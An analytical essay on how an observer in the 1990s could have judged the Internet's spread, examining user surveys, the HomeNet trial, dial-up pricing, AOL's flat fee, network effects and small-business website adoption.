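In June 1995, 32% of online users told the Times Mirror Center that they would miss going online "a lot." The figure was higher for home computers (63%), newspapers (58%), cable television (54%) and CD-ROM drives (40%). The Los Angeles Times' *Many On-Line Users Not All That Hooked on Cyberspace* (1995) presented the results as a sign that many new users weren't "smitten by cyberspace."

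These comparisons are not quite fair. According to the Times Mirror Center's *Technology and On-Line Use 1995 Topline* (1995), interviewers asked about computers only if people used theirs at least once every few weeks, and about newspapers only if they read one regularly. Correcting for this makes little difference to the comparison with computers. About 8% of subscribers to online services went online less than once every few weeks. If none of them would have missed the service a lot, excluding them raises the share of subscribers who would have from 32% to only about 35%.

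The comparison with newspapers is less secure. Regular newspaper readers usually read one most days, whereas only 46% of subscribers went online three or more days a week. If everyone who would have missed going online a lot belonged to that group, about 70% of the group would have missed it a lot, more than the figure for newspapers. That assumption is extreme, but the survey could not show that regular online users were less attached to going online than regular newspaper readers were to their newspapers.

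Strong attachment to a medium did not secure its future either. Between February 1994 and June 1995, the share of regular newspaper readers who said they would miss newspapers a lot fell from 67% to 58%.

When Pew asked online users the same question in October 1996, the result had hardly changed, at 34%, but new and experienced users answered very differently. The Pew Research Center's *October 1996 Technology On-Line Re-Interview* (1996) also gives the share of users who had started at each time, which makes it possible to estimate the result for people who had started about a year earlier.

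| When they first went online | Share of online users, October 1996 | Would miss it a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Within the last six months | 26% | 24% |
| About a year ago | 38% | about 30% (estimated) |
| Two or three years ago | 24% | 40% |
| More than three years ago | 12% | 55% |

Nearly two-thirds of users had started in about the previous year, and these newcomers were less attached, which lowered the average. A technology that is spreading fast will always have many inexperienced users, so average attachment can stay low even if people grow more attached every year.

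### Learning or dropping out

The differences in the table do not prove that experience makes people more attached to the service. The same pattern would appear if nobody's opinion changed but people with little use for it gradually left. It would also appear if people who went online before late 1993, when doing so took more effort, had been keener from the start.

Suppose there are 100 new users, 24 of whom would miss going online a lot. For those 24 to make up 55% of the users who remain, all 24 would have to stay and 56 of the other 76 would have to quit.

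In 1996 Pew called back people it had interviewed before, and 197 of them said they no longer went online. They were about one in six of everyone Pew reached, including the 1,003 current users who completed the interview. Comparing the 197 with only the 194 people interviewed in both 1995 and 1996 would wrongly suggest that half of all users had quit. The Pew Research Center's *News Attracts Most Internet Users* (1996) explains that the people called back came from several earlier surveys, not only the one in 1995.

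If one in six users left each year, 42 of the original 100 would be gone after three years. Even if all 42 were among the less attached, the 24 more attached users would make up 41% of the remaining 58. Dropping out would then explain at most 17 of the 31 percentage points between the newest users and the most experienced. But this estimate depends heavily on the time between interviews, and Pew had first interviewed some of these people 16 months earlier and others more recently. If the average gap was eight months, nearly a quarter of users were leaving each year, and dropping out alone could explain the whole difference.

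That would still require everyone who quit to be among the less attached, which is unlikely. Many of the 197 former users told Pew Research Center they had stopped because they lost access, as might happen when someone changes jobs or leaves college. Others no longer had a use for the Internet or weren't interested in it.

Interviews with the same 194 people in both years provide more direct evidence. Of those who said in 1995 that they would not miss going online at all, only 21% gave the same answer in 1996. This finding is weaker than it looks because that group probably had fewer than 30 people. They had also started with the lowest possible answer, so their answers could only stay the same or rise, and the survey did not ask the question of people who had stopped going online.

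Changes in what these people did are more convincing. Nearly half (47%) used e-mail more often than in 1995. Of those who had never used it, more than half now used it at least occasionally, and 27% used it at least three days a week. Half of those who had gone online only for work or only for pleasure now did both. They had found new uses for the Internet since they started, so learning must explain part of the difference, although the surveys cannot show how much.

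Pew found a similar difference in November 1998, when 26% of people who had started using the Internet in the past year said they would miss it a lot, compared with 49% of more experienced users. By then, 40% of newcomers had never attended college, compared with 22% of experienced users, but newcomers were still about as attached to the Internet as those of 1996 had been.

If few people who would value the Internet had remained offline, each year's newcomers should have been less attached to it than the previous year's. They were not, which was evidence that the Internet might spread further. An observer who had fitted a curve to the survey totals and concluded that use would stop at around half of adults had reason to reconsider.

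### What non-users said

The answers from people who were offline were much less encouraging. When Pew Research Center asked non-users in 1998 how worried they were about missing something, 57% said not at all, 22% not very, 10% a fair amount and 7% a great deal.

Since 59% of adults were offline in 1998, the offline adults who worried a fair amount or more made up about 10% of all adults. The share online rose by about that much by 2000. The worried non-users may have been the next to join, but nobody tracked them to find out. Growth over the following five years was too large to come from this group alone, so many of the later users must have been unworried in 1998 or too young to be surveyed.

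The question measured how much people worried about missing out, and people do not worry about missing something if they have little idea what it would do for them. That may be why the answers did not predict well who would eventually go online.

### What HomeNet's households did

HomeNet, a trial run by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, was close to an ideal test of the technology acceptance model. The researchers surveyed families who had no Internet access at home, then connected them and recorded how they used the Internet. They lent each family a Macintosh computer and provided a modem, an extra telephone line and an Internet account for every member who wanted one. They also offered training and a telephone help desk.

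*HomeNet* (Kraut, Scherlis and colleagues, 1996) describes the first five months of the trial, with 157 people in 48 families. Before they were connected, participants rated how useful they found home computers for purposes such as work, education and entertainment, and how much they valued particular applications, including e-mail. Neither rating predicted how much they later used the Internet.

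This result counts against relying on early ratings, but it does not completely refute Davis. The questions were about computers and their applications in general, whereas the model concerns beliefs about the particular system people will use. But many of these people could not have given an informed opinion of the Internet, since they had never used it at home and 21% had never used a computer.

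They also misjudged how they would use it. Before the trial, they expected computers to help with schoolwork, learning and household chores, and did not see them as especially useful for keeping in touch with people. Once they were online, chatting quickly became the main use, particularly among teenagers.

People's ratings of their own computer skills did predict their use, which fits Fenech's finding about confidence. Income and education made no difference to use once the equipment was free. Even with simplified software, families struggled with forgotten passwords, busy signals and faulty telephone lines, and they asked the staff for help 122 times in the first six weeks.

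Of the 157 people with free accounts, 31 never logged in during the first 22 weeks. About three-quarters of participants logged in each week at the beginning, but only about half did by week 22. Part of the decline came when school ended for the summer. Still, someone who saw these records in the fall of 1995 might well have concluded that the novelty was wearing off.

### E-mail and the people who stayed

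The researchers later enlarged the trial to 110 households. Kraut and colleagues analyzed a year of records for 229 people in those households. They treated Web use as a measure of demand for information and entertainment, and e-mail use as a measure of demand for personal communication.

The paper reports that people used e-mail in 44% of sessions and the Web in 25%. Those percentages match the share of sessions in which each service was used alone or first. Counting every session in the paper's data that included each service gives 49% for e-mail and 38% for the Web, a smaller difference. The software did not count sessions in which people only checked for new mail, so e-mail's true share was higher. When people used both services in one session, they opened e-mail first 75% of the time.

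People used both e-mail and the Web less in the second half of the year than in the first, but Web use declined more. People tended to spend more time online the week after they used e-mail more than usual, and less time online after a week of unusually heavy Web use. Both effects were small.

E-mail use also predicted who would still be online at the end of the year. The researchers followed 179 people whose households kept the equipment for at least 52 weeks, and divided them in half by how much they used e-mail relative to the Web. They counted people as having stopped if they did nothing online in the last four weeks. Of the half that used relatively more e-mail, 78% were still online, compared with 60% of the other half. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for computer skill, age and sex.

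Across the two halves, about three in ten people stopped within a year even though the equipment and connection were free. This is more than the one in six who had quit in Pew's survey, but the figures are not directly comparable because most of Pew's users had gone online by choice or through work or school, whereas the HomeNet families had accepted an invitation.

Kraut and colleagues suggest that people kept returning to e-mail because messages need replies and because the friendships and family ties behind them are ongoing. Someone who visits a website to check the weather or download a game has less reason to go back once the task is done. In the records, people were three to five times as likely to return to an e-mail address as to a website, which fits this explanation.

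The trial does not prove that e-mail made people stay online, because people with many friends online had more reason both to write e-mail and to keep their connection. The researchers may have strengthened this effect by finding families through journalism teachers, students who worked on school newspapers, and board members of neighborhood organizations, so many participants already knew others in the trial. People used e-mail more when school was in session, which suggests that these ties mattered.

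The sample was also small and came from one city. The families were richer and better educated than the general population, though more varied than Internet users were at the time. In 1995 and 1996 the Web offered much less than it did later, and it was slow over the 14.4-kilobit modems the families received.

National surveys suggest that e-mail was important but also show Web use catching up quickly. According to Pew, the share of online users who used e-mail at least once a week rose from 53% in 1995 to 64% in 1996, while the share who had used the Web in the past week rose from 12% to 51%. People with more experience online also used the Web more. Of those who had been online for more than three years, 49% had used it the day before, compared with 15% of those who had started within the past six months.

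The Web's usefulness only partly explains why it spread. For many households, e-mail was the first lasting reason to be online. Once a family had a connection for e-mail, trying the Web cost little extra, so the Web could gain users who would not have paid for it alone. Asking only whether people found the Web useful would have missed much of what kept them online.

### What an observer could have learned in 1995

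In 1995 most of the public could not have given an informed opinion about how useful the Internet was. When the Times Mirror Center asked people whether they had heard of it and what it was, 42% had not heard of it or were not sure, and only 23% described it as a computer network. An average rating from the whole population would mainly have reflected how few people knew about it.

People who were online did not seem very attached to the Internet, and an observer relying only on their answers would probably have underestimated it. The best sign that they valued it was e-mail. Of those who used e-mail for personal reasons, 59% said they communicated more often with family and friends because of it. This is stronger evidence than a general opinion that a technology is useful, because they were describing a change in their own lives.

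The observer could also have learned more by separating new users from experienced ones in a single survey, and by calling the same people again a year later to see whether they had become more attached and how many had quit. The people who quit matter as much as those who stayed, since attachment among the remaining users can rise simply because the others have left. In the 1995 comparison, home computers had the most attached users of anything, even though many households had given theirs up.

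Such a study can be done in months. In HomeNet, many of the people who favored the Web over e-mail dropped out within two or three months, and the difference in retention between them and those who favored e-mail stopped growing after four months. An observer who followed a few hundred new users through the second half of 1995, and asked those who quit whether they had lost access or interest, could have had useful evidence about retention by the end of the year.

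## Checking price, access and the number of other users

People who would find a technology useful may go without it if they can't afford it, can't get it where they live, or know nobody else who has it. These three obstacles kept Americans offline in the early 1990s. They shrank at different times, so an observer could have followed each one separately.

### Computers and modems

Households needed a modem to go online, but many that had one did not use it. In the year to June 1995, 7 million more American homes acquired a modem, and more than 8 million homes were still not using theirs. The Times Mirror Center found that most of the unused modems were in fairly new computers, with 486 or Pentium processors, so old equipment was not the main obstacle.

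Getting online cost much more for families without a computer. At 1996 prices, a basic computer and a modem cost about $36 a month when spread over three years, nearly twice the price of a $20 Internet account. A family that had already bought a computer for schoolwork or games paid only for the account.

Computers were also getting cheaper. In early 1997 Compaq released a home computer for $999, without a monitor. According to NTIA, the share of households with a computer rose from 24.1% in 1994 to 42.1% in 1998. The Times Mirror Center had found in 1995 that recent buyers were younger, less educated and more often middle-income than earlier ones. Fewer of them used online services, so rising computer sales did not immediately bring a matching rise in Internet users.

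Modems also became faster. America Online sent members a letter explaining how to switch from 9.6 to 14.4 kilobits a second and warning that some cities did not yet have the faster connections (Slivka, 2017, *AOL in December, 1994*). By October 1996, the most common modem among online users ran at 28.8 kilobits a second, and only 7% had one of 9.6 or slower, according to Pew Research Center. At full speed, a 100-kilobyte picture took 83 seconds to download at 9.6 kilobits a second and 28 seconds at 28.8.

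### Local calls in America and Europe

Dial-up users paid an Internet provider for access and a telephone company for the line. In most of the United States, a local call of any length cost nothing beyond the monthly line rental, while most European telephone companies charged by the minute. Paltridge (1996) compared prices in *Information Infrastructure Convergence and Pricing*, a paper for the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries. At daytime rates, 20 hours of local calls a month cost nothing extra in Florida, $59 with BT, Britain's largest telephone company, and $90 in Switzerland.

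Many people went online in the evening, when calls were often cheaper. The table uses Paltridge's evening prices, in dollars adjusted for differences in purchasing power.

| 20 evening hours a month, 1995 | Telephone line and calls | Internet provider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | $11 | $21 | $32 |
| Finland | $18 | $19 | $37 |
| Britain (BT, with discounts) | $36 | $15 | $51 |
| New York City | $43 | $21 | $64 |
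| Germany | $21 | $108 | $129 |
| Switzerland | $104 | $47 | $151 |

Per-minute call charges explain only part of these differences. New Yorkers also paid by the minute, and their total cost was higher than the British one. In Germany, Internet providers' fees cost users far more than call charges did. Paltridge blames high provider prices largely on telephone monopolies, which charged providers heavily for the lines they needed.

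The provider prices are rough because Paltridge usually took them from one company per country. In Spain, the company he chose in August 1995 charged $219 for 20 hours, while another charged $35 in November.

OECD researchers found a strong correlation between cheap local calls and heavy Internet use across countries, according to Tech Monitor. They thought cost did more to keep Europeans offline than the dominance of English or American culture. But Finland, Sweden and Iceland, which had some of the highest use, were also rich, so the correlation doesn't prove that cheap calls caused the heavy use.

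The gap in total cost did not last. By 1999 British providers had begun offering accounts without a subscription, which brought the total cost of off-peak access down to about the American level, according to The Register's *UK Net access as cheap as US* (1999). Going from 20 to 40 off-peak hours a month still added $17 to a British telephone bill and only $2 to an American one. But by 2001 Oftel, the British telephone regulator, was reporting in *UK Cheaper Than California for Unmetered Internet Access* that Britain had the lower price even for unlimited use.

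### Providers within a local call

Free local calls helped only people with a provider nearby, since American telephone companies charged by the minute for longer distances. Providers therefore had a strong reason to set up close to their customers. Greenstein (2000) explains in *Commercialization of the Internet* that they could do so even in small towns, because an entrepreneur could copy the banks of modems that universities already ran for staff and students. These used ordinary commercial equipment, so the entrepreneur had only to add billing software and could cover the costs with several hundred customers.

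Greenstein counted more than 3,200 internet service providers in the fall of 1996 and just under 6,000 two years later. They offered 14,000 local telephone numbers at the first count and 65,000 at the second. Most of the growth in rural areas came from local firms, some of which were computer shops that sold internet access as a sideline.

Greenstein's *Universal Service in the Digital Age* estimated from an early list of these numbers that just under three-quarters of Americans had easy access to an ISP and about 15% had only costly access. Downes and Greenstein's *Universal Access and Local Commercial Internet Markets* used a list of 40,000 numbers from the fall of 1997 and estimated that over 92% had easy access and about 4.5% had only costly access. The 92% could reach at least seven ISPs with a local call. Some of the improvement may come from a more complete list, but by then few people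 were offline because of where they lived.

At the end of 1998, only about a quarter of households had Internet access. Greenstein concludes that most people in cities and suburbs who stayed offline did so for lack of demand rather than supply. Lack of demand here includes cases where people wanted the Internet but could not afford a computer.

### America Online's flat fee

Most Americans could make the call for free, but the big online services still charged them by the hour. Savetz (1993) lists America Online's charge as $3.50 for each hour beyond the first five, and it was still $2.95 in 1996. Small ISPs began offering unlimited access for a flat monthly fee in 1994, according to The Spokesman-Review. Time's *AT&T Rewires the Net* reports that AT&T then offered its 80 million residential telephone customers a choice of five free hours a month or unlimited access for $19.95.

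Customers were already switching companies. Pew Research Center found that between June 1995 and October 1996, the share of online users who subscribed to CompuServe fell from 14% to 7%, and Prodigy's share fell from 15% to 6%. America Online's share rose from 20% to 29%, and the share using ISPs rose from under 10% to nearly 20%. The online population grew by more than half over the same period, so CompuServe lost only about a fifth of its customers and Prodigy more than a third. An observer who followed either CompuServe or Prodigy would have seen decline while the Internet was spreading quickly.

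America Online announced its own unlimited plan, at $19.95 a month, in late October 1996. The Spokesman-Review's *Aol Woos Customers With Flat Rate* describes it as an attempt to stop customers from leaving for cheaper providers. The plan saved money only for members who were online for more than about 8.4 hours a month. Press figures collected by Columbia University suggest that in May 1996 two-thirds of members stayed within the five hours included in the old fee, so the new fee was twice what most members had been paying.

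America Online also offered three hours for $4.95, but it planned to move existing members to the flat fee on December 1 unless they objected. Washington state's attorney general negotiated more time and information for those members, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Business memo new pricing plan* (1996). The number of people on the flat fee is therefore a poor measure of how many preferred it.

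There is better evidence that people like flat fees. *The history of communications and its implications for the Internet* (Odlyzko, 2000) describes experiments in the 1970s in which the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, offered customers a choice of plans. Typically more than 60% of those who made almost no calls kept the flat rate, though they would have saved the most by giving it up. They feared a large bill, overestimated how much they called, and disliked thinking about the cost of each call.

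Even tiny charges reduced use in a later experiment called INDEX. Its 56 participants downloaded an average of 193 megabytes each during a free week. Odlyzko calculates that they averaged 143 megabytes a week when the price was below one cent a megabyte, and 64 when it was between one and two cents. At two cents, downloading 193 megabytes would have cost about $4.

The time America Online's customers spent online rose steeply after the company switched to a flat monthly fee. Odlyzko also gives figures for French home users, who continued to pay for calls by the minute.

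| Average minutes online per day | America Online | France |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 1996 | 14 | 8 |
| Third quarter of 1997 | 40 | 15 |
| Third quarter of 1998 | 47 | 15 |
| Third quarter of 1999 | 55 | 17 |
| First quarter of 2000 | 64 | 16 |

The French figures are for a single month in each quarter. French use nearly doubled in the same year without a flat fee, so some of America Online's growth would probably have happened without one too. After that, French use barely changed while American use kept rising, as one would expect from the difference in pricing. Yet the number of French users grew from 150,000 to 3 million over these years. Paying by the minute seems to have limited how long people stayed online more than whether they joined, although 3 million was only about one in twenty French people.

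America Online had not prepared for the extra use. It had expected a 50% increase, but use doubled, its spokesman said in The Harvard Crimson's *America Off Line*. Members got busy signals, some sued, and the company stopped recruiting for a time. Others stayed connected all day for fear of not getting back on, so the figures for time online overstate how much they used the service. The company began asking members every 45 minutes whether they were still there, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AOL Disconnects Subscribers Who Don’t Appear to Be Using Service*.

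The congestion was predictable. Paltridge had described a trial in Hull, England, in which customers paid nine cents a call regardless of its length. Some stayed connected almost permanently, and others could not log on.

### Income and education

Even after nearly everyone could reach a provider with a local call, richer and better-educated Americans were far more likely to be online. The first two columns of this table come from NTIA, and the third is the second divided by the first.

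| Households, December 1998 | Had a computer | Had Internet access | Access among computer owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| College degree | 68.7% | 48.9% | 71% |
| Elementary schooling only | 7.9% | 3.1% | 39% |
| Urban, income over $75,000 | 76.5% | 62.0% | 81% |
| Rural, income $5,000–$9,999 | 8.1% | 2.9% | 36% |

Households headed by college graduates were about 16 times as likely to have Internet access as those headed by someone with only elementary schooling. Most of that gap came from computer ownership, since the gradu
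households were almost nine times as likely to own a computer. Among households that had a computer, those headed by graduates were less than twice as likely to have Internet access.

People with more education usually have higher incomes, so the table cannot be used to separate the effect of skill from that of cost. In the HomeNet trial, where the equipment was free, confidence with computers affected use but income and education did not. This suggests that cost accounted for much of the national gap, though the HomeNet families were better off than average.

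The government also asked households that had a computer but had never had Internet access why they didn't have it. According to NTIA, 25.7% did not want it and 16.8% named cost, including 4.8% who would have had to make a toll call. Only 2.7% said it was too hard to use. Among computer owners who had given up their Internet access, cost was the most common reason, at 15%, and only 7% said they didn't want it. Poorer households were the most likely to name cost, so lower prices could be expected to bring some of them online.

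Gaps in access were still widening between 1997 and 1998. According to SSTI, the gap between the best- and least-educated households grew by 25%, and the gap between the richest and poorest by 29%. The groups that were behind were still joining, however. NTIA found that access grew faster that year among Black households (45%) than among white ones (41%), yet the gap between them widened from 13.5 to 18.6 percentage points.

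### The value of other people's connections

A technology has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. E-mail, the most valued use in surveys of the time, has a strong network effect because nobody can use it alone. *Critical Mass and Network Evolution in Telecommunications* (Economides and Himmelberg, 1994) defines critical mass as the smallest network that can sustain itself, given its costs and the structure of the market. Below that size, too few people find the network worth the price.

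**Illustration, with invented numbers.** Suppose Internet access costs $20 a month, and being able to e-mail any one of a person's 50 contacts is worth $2 a month. If e-mail is the only attraction, access pays once 10 contacts are online, because 10 × $2 = $20. If the Web alone is worth $10 a month, the contacts need to supply only the other $10, and 5 are enough. In general:

contacts needed = (monthly price − value of the Web alone) / value per contact

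In June 1995, 14% of American adults were online. If a person's contacts were a random sample of adults, someone with 50 contacts would have had about 7 online. E-mail alone would not have been enough with so few, but e-mail and the Web together would have been. By September 1996, 22% of adults were online, so the same person would have had 11 contacts online, and e-mail alone would have been enough.

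A person's contacts are not a random sample of the population. A college student in 1995 might have had 30 friends online while a retired farmer had none. The Internet could therefore be well worth its price to one group long before it was to the country as a whole, and spread from there.

According to Metcalfe's law, a popular rule, the value of a network rises with the square of its number of users, so doubling the users quadruples the value. Odlyzko argues that this exaggerates a network's value, because people mostly communicate with a small and slowly changing group. When American telephone companies connected their separate networks in the early 1900s, the rule implied a large jump in value, but prices generally fell and the number of subscribers grew more slowly. On this view, a forecaster should check how many of a person's own contacts are online before looking at the national total.

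America Online had agreed to exchange e-mail with other services because its customers pressed for it. Someone who left CompuServe for an ISP could therefore keep writing to the same friends. The network effect helped the Internet as a whole more than any one company, which probably made it easier to change providers without going offline.

The economists Austan Goolsbee and Peter Klenow looked for such effects in a 1997 survey of 110,000 American households. In *Evidence on Learning and Network Externalities in the Diffusion of Home Computers* (2002), they report that people were more likely to buy their first computer if many households in their area, or many of their friends and relatives, already had one. Neighbors who own computers can encourage a family to buy one by being people to email, and also by teaching the family to use it or fixing its modem.

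Similar people live near one another and make friends, so they might buy computers at the same time without influencing each other. Goolsbee and Klenow controlled for many household characteristics, and further tests suggested that unmeasured differences between cities were unlikely to explain the result. The influence seemed to come from experienced, heavy users and to be connected with e-mail and the Internet, not with any particular kind of software. This fits a network effect, but experienced users are also the best teachers, and without an experiment it is hard to say how much the network effect and teaching each contributed.

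### Websites and their readers

The Web had a network effect, since more readers gave people a reason to publish and more sites gave people a reason to read. Matthew Gray, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that counted websites by following links from one to another.

| Date | Websites counted by Gray |
|---|---|
| June 1993 | 130 |
| June 1994 | 2,738 |
| June 1995 | 23,500 |
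| June 1996 | about 230,000 (estimate) |

The number of websites grew roughly tenfold between June 1995 and June 1996, while the number of Americans who had tried the Web grew about fivefold between June 1995 and October 1996. Sites were multiplying faster than readers, perhaps because publishing was cheap or because owners expected a larger audience later. These totals don't show whether sites were attracting readers or the reverse, and many of the new sites may have had few readers.

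Web reading was also increasing quickly. According to the press figures at Columbia University, America Online handled 30 million requests for Web addresses a day in July 1996 and 100 million by early November, before the flat fee began. Average time online had hardly changed between the second and third quarters, so members were probably shifting from the company's own pages to the Web as well as spending more time online.

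### Questions to ask about price and access

Someone judging a new technology should ask who pays for it, because the user often doesn't. In Apollo, a Pennsylvania town of 2,300 people, a bank gave its customers an hour of free Internet access a day to promote home banking, and Paltridge reports that extra loans covered the cost. Only about 550 of its 8,000 customers (7%) signed up, at least at first, while about 350 people who weren't customers paid the bank $100 a year to join.

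It also matters whether the price will last once people use the product heavily. In 1996 an observer could have asked what would happen to America Online's costs if members tripled their time online. The company raised its fee by 10% in April 1998, saying it needed to keep up with the cost of increased use, according to CNNfn's *AOL hikes monthly fee* (1998). The higher price did not stop the growth. The figures at Columbia University show more than 15 million members by early 1999, about twice as many as when the flat fee began. The outcome would be less certain for a product that a company sells far below cost.

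The number of people who own the necessary equipment limits adoption, but that number can rise. In late 1998, 42% of households had a computer, and a forecaster could reasonably have treated that figure as the approximate limit on home Internet access. Access had almost reached that level by August 2000 and continued to grow, because people were still buying computers, some in order to go online.

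Finally, anyone judging a new technology should find out how useful it is to someone whose friends do not have it. National surveys in the 1990s covered how people used the Internet but seldom how many of their friends were online. A follow-up study of new users could have recorded both and compared how often people with few friends online and people with many kept using the Internet. If most of those with few friends online kept using it, the technology could spread without first reaching a critical mass.

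## Looking at what small businesses did with the Web

Counts of businesses using the Internet hide large differences in what they did with it. A plumber who checks e-mail once a day and a manufacturer that takes most of its orders through a website both count as users. Adoption is shallow if a firm adds e-mail, browsing or a page about itself and otherwise works as before, and deep if the firm changes how it buys, sells or runs its operations. In 2001 more than half of small American employers used the Internet for business, but fewer than one in ten sold anything directly from a website.

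### The poll of 2001

The most detailed evidence comes from a survey for the National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB), an association of small-business owners. Gallup interviewed 752 employers between April 22 and May 18, 2001. Pratt's *E-Biz* (2002) describes the sample as firms with 1 to 249 employees, drawn from a Dun & Bradstreet list. More than a quarter of the interviews were with firms of 20 or more employees, but the overall percentages are close to those for the smallest firms, so the pollsters evidently weighted the results to reflect how common small firms are.

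*U.S. Small Business Internet Use Reaches 57 Percent* (International Information Programs, 2001), a State Department page, reprints NFIB's summary. The table combines that summary with Pratt's figures, and its last column converts each result into a share of all small employers.

| Spring 2001 | Share of the firms in question | Share of all small employers |
|---|---|---|
| Used the Internet for business | 57% of employers | 57% |
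| E-mailed customers or suppliers | 83% of those online | 47% |
| Bought goods or services online | 61% of those online | 35% |
| Had a website | 61% of those online | 35% |
| Sold directly from the website | 24% of those with a site | 8% |
| Thought the site had raised profits | 8% of those with a site | 3% |

Pratt writes in the summary that 35% of small businesses sold online, but the detailed results show that this was 35% of the 288 firms with websites, or about 12% of small employers. The 35% is still higher than NFIB's figure of 24% for site owners. The two figures may come from different questions, one about whether a firm offered goods on its site and the other about whether it had earned any revenue from selling them there.

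The figure for profits is the least reliable. NFIB's summary puts the share of owners who thought their profits had risen at 8%, while a chart in Pratt's report appears to show 46%. Pratt also reports that 27% of site owners said their online revenue had exceeded the cost of running and promoting the site over the previous three to six months. Another 38% had roughly broken even, and 16% had lost money. The 8% figure is hard to reconcile with the 27% whose sites earned more than they cost.

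Most sites were cheap, so they did not have to bring in much to break even. Among site owners, 15% had paid nothing to build their site, 20% had paid less than $1,000, and about a third did not know what they had spent. A third paid less than $50 a month to keep the site running, an amount one extra customer might cover. The average site was only 21 months old, so many owners had little experience to judge it by.

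### Why firms had websites, and why others did not

Most sites worked as advertisements. According to Pratt, 58% of owners said their site led to sales at their place of business, and 52% said it led to orders by e-mail, fax or telephone. Two-thirds said it had brought new customers, and 62% said it had improved their competitive position. Owners can easily overestimate such benefits, since a customer who mentions the website might have found the shop anyway.

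Firms that were online but had no website most often told NFIB that their products were unsuited to online sales. The next most common reason was that they saw no benefit in having a site. More than a third said they had not got around to building one.

Firms that expected to stay offline for the next year gave similar answers. Pratt reports that 76% of them saw no benefit in the Internet, while only 7% said that service cost too much and 2% that it was not yet available. Price and access had kept many households offline, but they were minor obstacles for these firms, and a lower price would probably have persuaded few of them to go online.

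Some firms without a website saw it as a way to sell online, and rejected it because they had nothing to sell that way. Many firms with a site used it to tell people where they were and what they did. A builder, for example, can't deliver an extension over the Internet but can show photographs of finished ones. Non-users may therefore have judged the Web by a use that mattered little to most of the firms that adopted it.

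### Surveys that asked different questions

The federal Small Business Administration (SBA) had been collecting surveys from private firms because the government had few figures of its own. In *E-commerce*, Williams (1999) compared three of these surveys from 1998. The share of small businesses that used the Internet for e-mail was 51%, 85% and 18%.

The 18% comes from by far the largest survey, of 50,931 businesses, but that survey asked each firm for its single main use of the Internet. A firm that sent e-mail every day but used the Internet even more for research would have counted only under research. The other surveys let firms name several uses, so their figures are not directly comparable with the 18%, despite the larger sample behind it.

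Williams's summary also states that 78% of small-business owners gave reaching new and potential customers as their primary reason for having a website. But the body of the report shows that owners could give more than one reason. In the same survey, by the accountants Arthur Andersen and the association National Small Business United, 65% named selling and 62% named providing information more efficiently, so these can't all be primary reasons. The survey covered 504 businesses, and 23% of those using the Internet had a web page, so the 78% figure is probably based on fewer than 120 firms.

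Still, reaching customers came first in that survey, and new customers were the most common benefit in NFIB's. A third poll, which Gallup conducted for Verizon, supports this. ClickZ's *Small Businesses Still Shy Away from E-Commerce* reports that the share of small firms with a site mainly for advertising rose from 8% in 1999 to 21% in 2000, while the share with one mainly for selling fell from 25% to 13%. Pratt, citing the same research, says that the share for selling stayed at 13%, but in both accounts the growth was in advertising.

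The surveys also used different definitions of a small business. *Small Business Expansions in Electronic Commerce* (Williams, 2000) found that researchers set the maximum size anywhere from 3 to 499 employees. Government figures in *Casting a Wide Net* (Robb and Reedy, 2011) show that in 2007, 31% of firms with one to four employees had a website, compared with 81% of those with 100 to 499. Two accurate surveys could therefore differ by tens of percentage points if one included more of the larger firms.

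### The forecast of 85%

In June 2000 the SBA published an estimate that 85% of small businesses would be doing business over the Web by 2002. Williams took the figure from a June 1999 *PC Magazine* article, which had taken it from the research firm IDC. The report's foreword included the condition "if current trends continue," but the executive summary left it out.

The report itself contained reasons for doubt. It put the share of small businesses already on the Web in 1998 at 67%, although Williams's report of the year before had given an IDC figure of 41% for Internet access that year. It also cited IDC's finding that about 85% of businesses with fewer than 100 employees used personal computers in 1999 and that just over 61% of those had Internet access, which implies that about 52% of small businesses were online that year.

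Extending the growth from 41% in 1998 to 52% in 1999 in a straight line gives about 85% in 2002. But reaching 85% would have required practically every small business with a computer to go online within three years, and growth usually slows as a market fills. NFIB found in 2001 that 16% of small employers still used no computer, a share that had barely changed in four or five years.

NFIB's poll roughly tests the forecast. Both concerned small American businesses, and the interviews took place less than a year before 2002 began. But IDC usually counted firms with fewer than 100 employees, whereas NFIB included larger ones and left out people who worked alone. A bigger difficulty is that the forecast did not define "doing business." The figure was 57% if the phrase meant any business use of the Internet, 35% if it meant having a website or buying online, and 8% if it meant selling directly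 from a site.

Even measures of access and use gave different results. Dun & Bradstreet's survey of the same year, reported in *Let's Get Small* (2001), found that two-thirds of small businesses had Internet access, about ten points more than NFIB's figure for business use. Of those with a website, 27% sold from it, and they averaged fewer than three online orders a month.

Firms still had time to reach the forecast level, and about a third of NFIB's offline employers expected to use the Internet for business within a year. If all of them had done so, the share using it would have reached about 71% by the spring of 2002. In 2004 the SBA Office of Advocacy reported that 73% of small businesses used Internet access services. The forecast was therefore too high even on its most generous reading and with two extra years allowed. As a forecast of online selling, it was too high by a factor of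 about ten.

Online selling did not catch up later in the decade either. Robb and Reedy report that 40.5% of American employers had a website in 2007 and 7.3% sold online. These figures cover employers of all sizes, so they are not a direct continuation of NFIB's. Canada's statistical agency asked about all three activities every year.

| Canadian firms | 2001 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Had Internet access | 71% | 87% |
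| Had a website | 29% | 41% |
| Sold over the Internet | 7% | 8% |

In the Canadian figures, websites kept spreading for six years while online selling hardly grew, so the number of new sites was a poor guide to how many firms would later sell online. Analysts in the 1990s often described a website as the first step toward online selling. In one scheme Williams describes, a firm begins with an online brochure, adds prices and a catalog, and eventually takes orders. Some firms did follow this path.

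New firms were more willing to sell online. Robb and Reedy followed 4,928 American businesses that started in 2004, and about 27% of those still operating in 2007 made sales over the Internet. A new firm doesn't have to replace an existing way of taking orders. Surveys of existing businesses can therefore miss deep adoption if it happens mainly in start-ups.

### Why changing how a firm works takes longer

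Larger workplaces were more likely to adopt the Internet, but most of them did not adopt it deeply either. In *Digital Dispersion*, Forman, Goldfarb and Greenstein (2002) studied 86,879 commercial establishments with 100 or more employees, using a marketing company's survey updated to the end of 2000. An establishment is a single workplace, so one large company could appear many times. They call their study a census, but it covered just under half of such workplaces, so they weighted the results to represent the rest.

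They distinguished two levels of Internet use, participation and enhancement. Participation means having at least basic Internet access, for purposes such as e-mail and browsing. Enhancement means having committed to at least two projects that are more demanding, such as moving purchasing, customer service or technical support onto Internet-based software. They estimated participation at 88.6% of establishments and enhancement at 12.6%, or 23.2% when establishments that were only experimenting with such projects are included.

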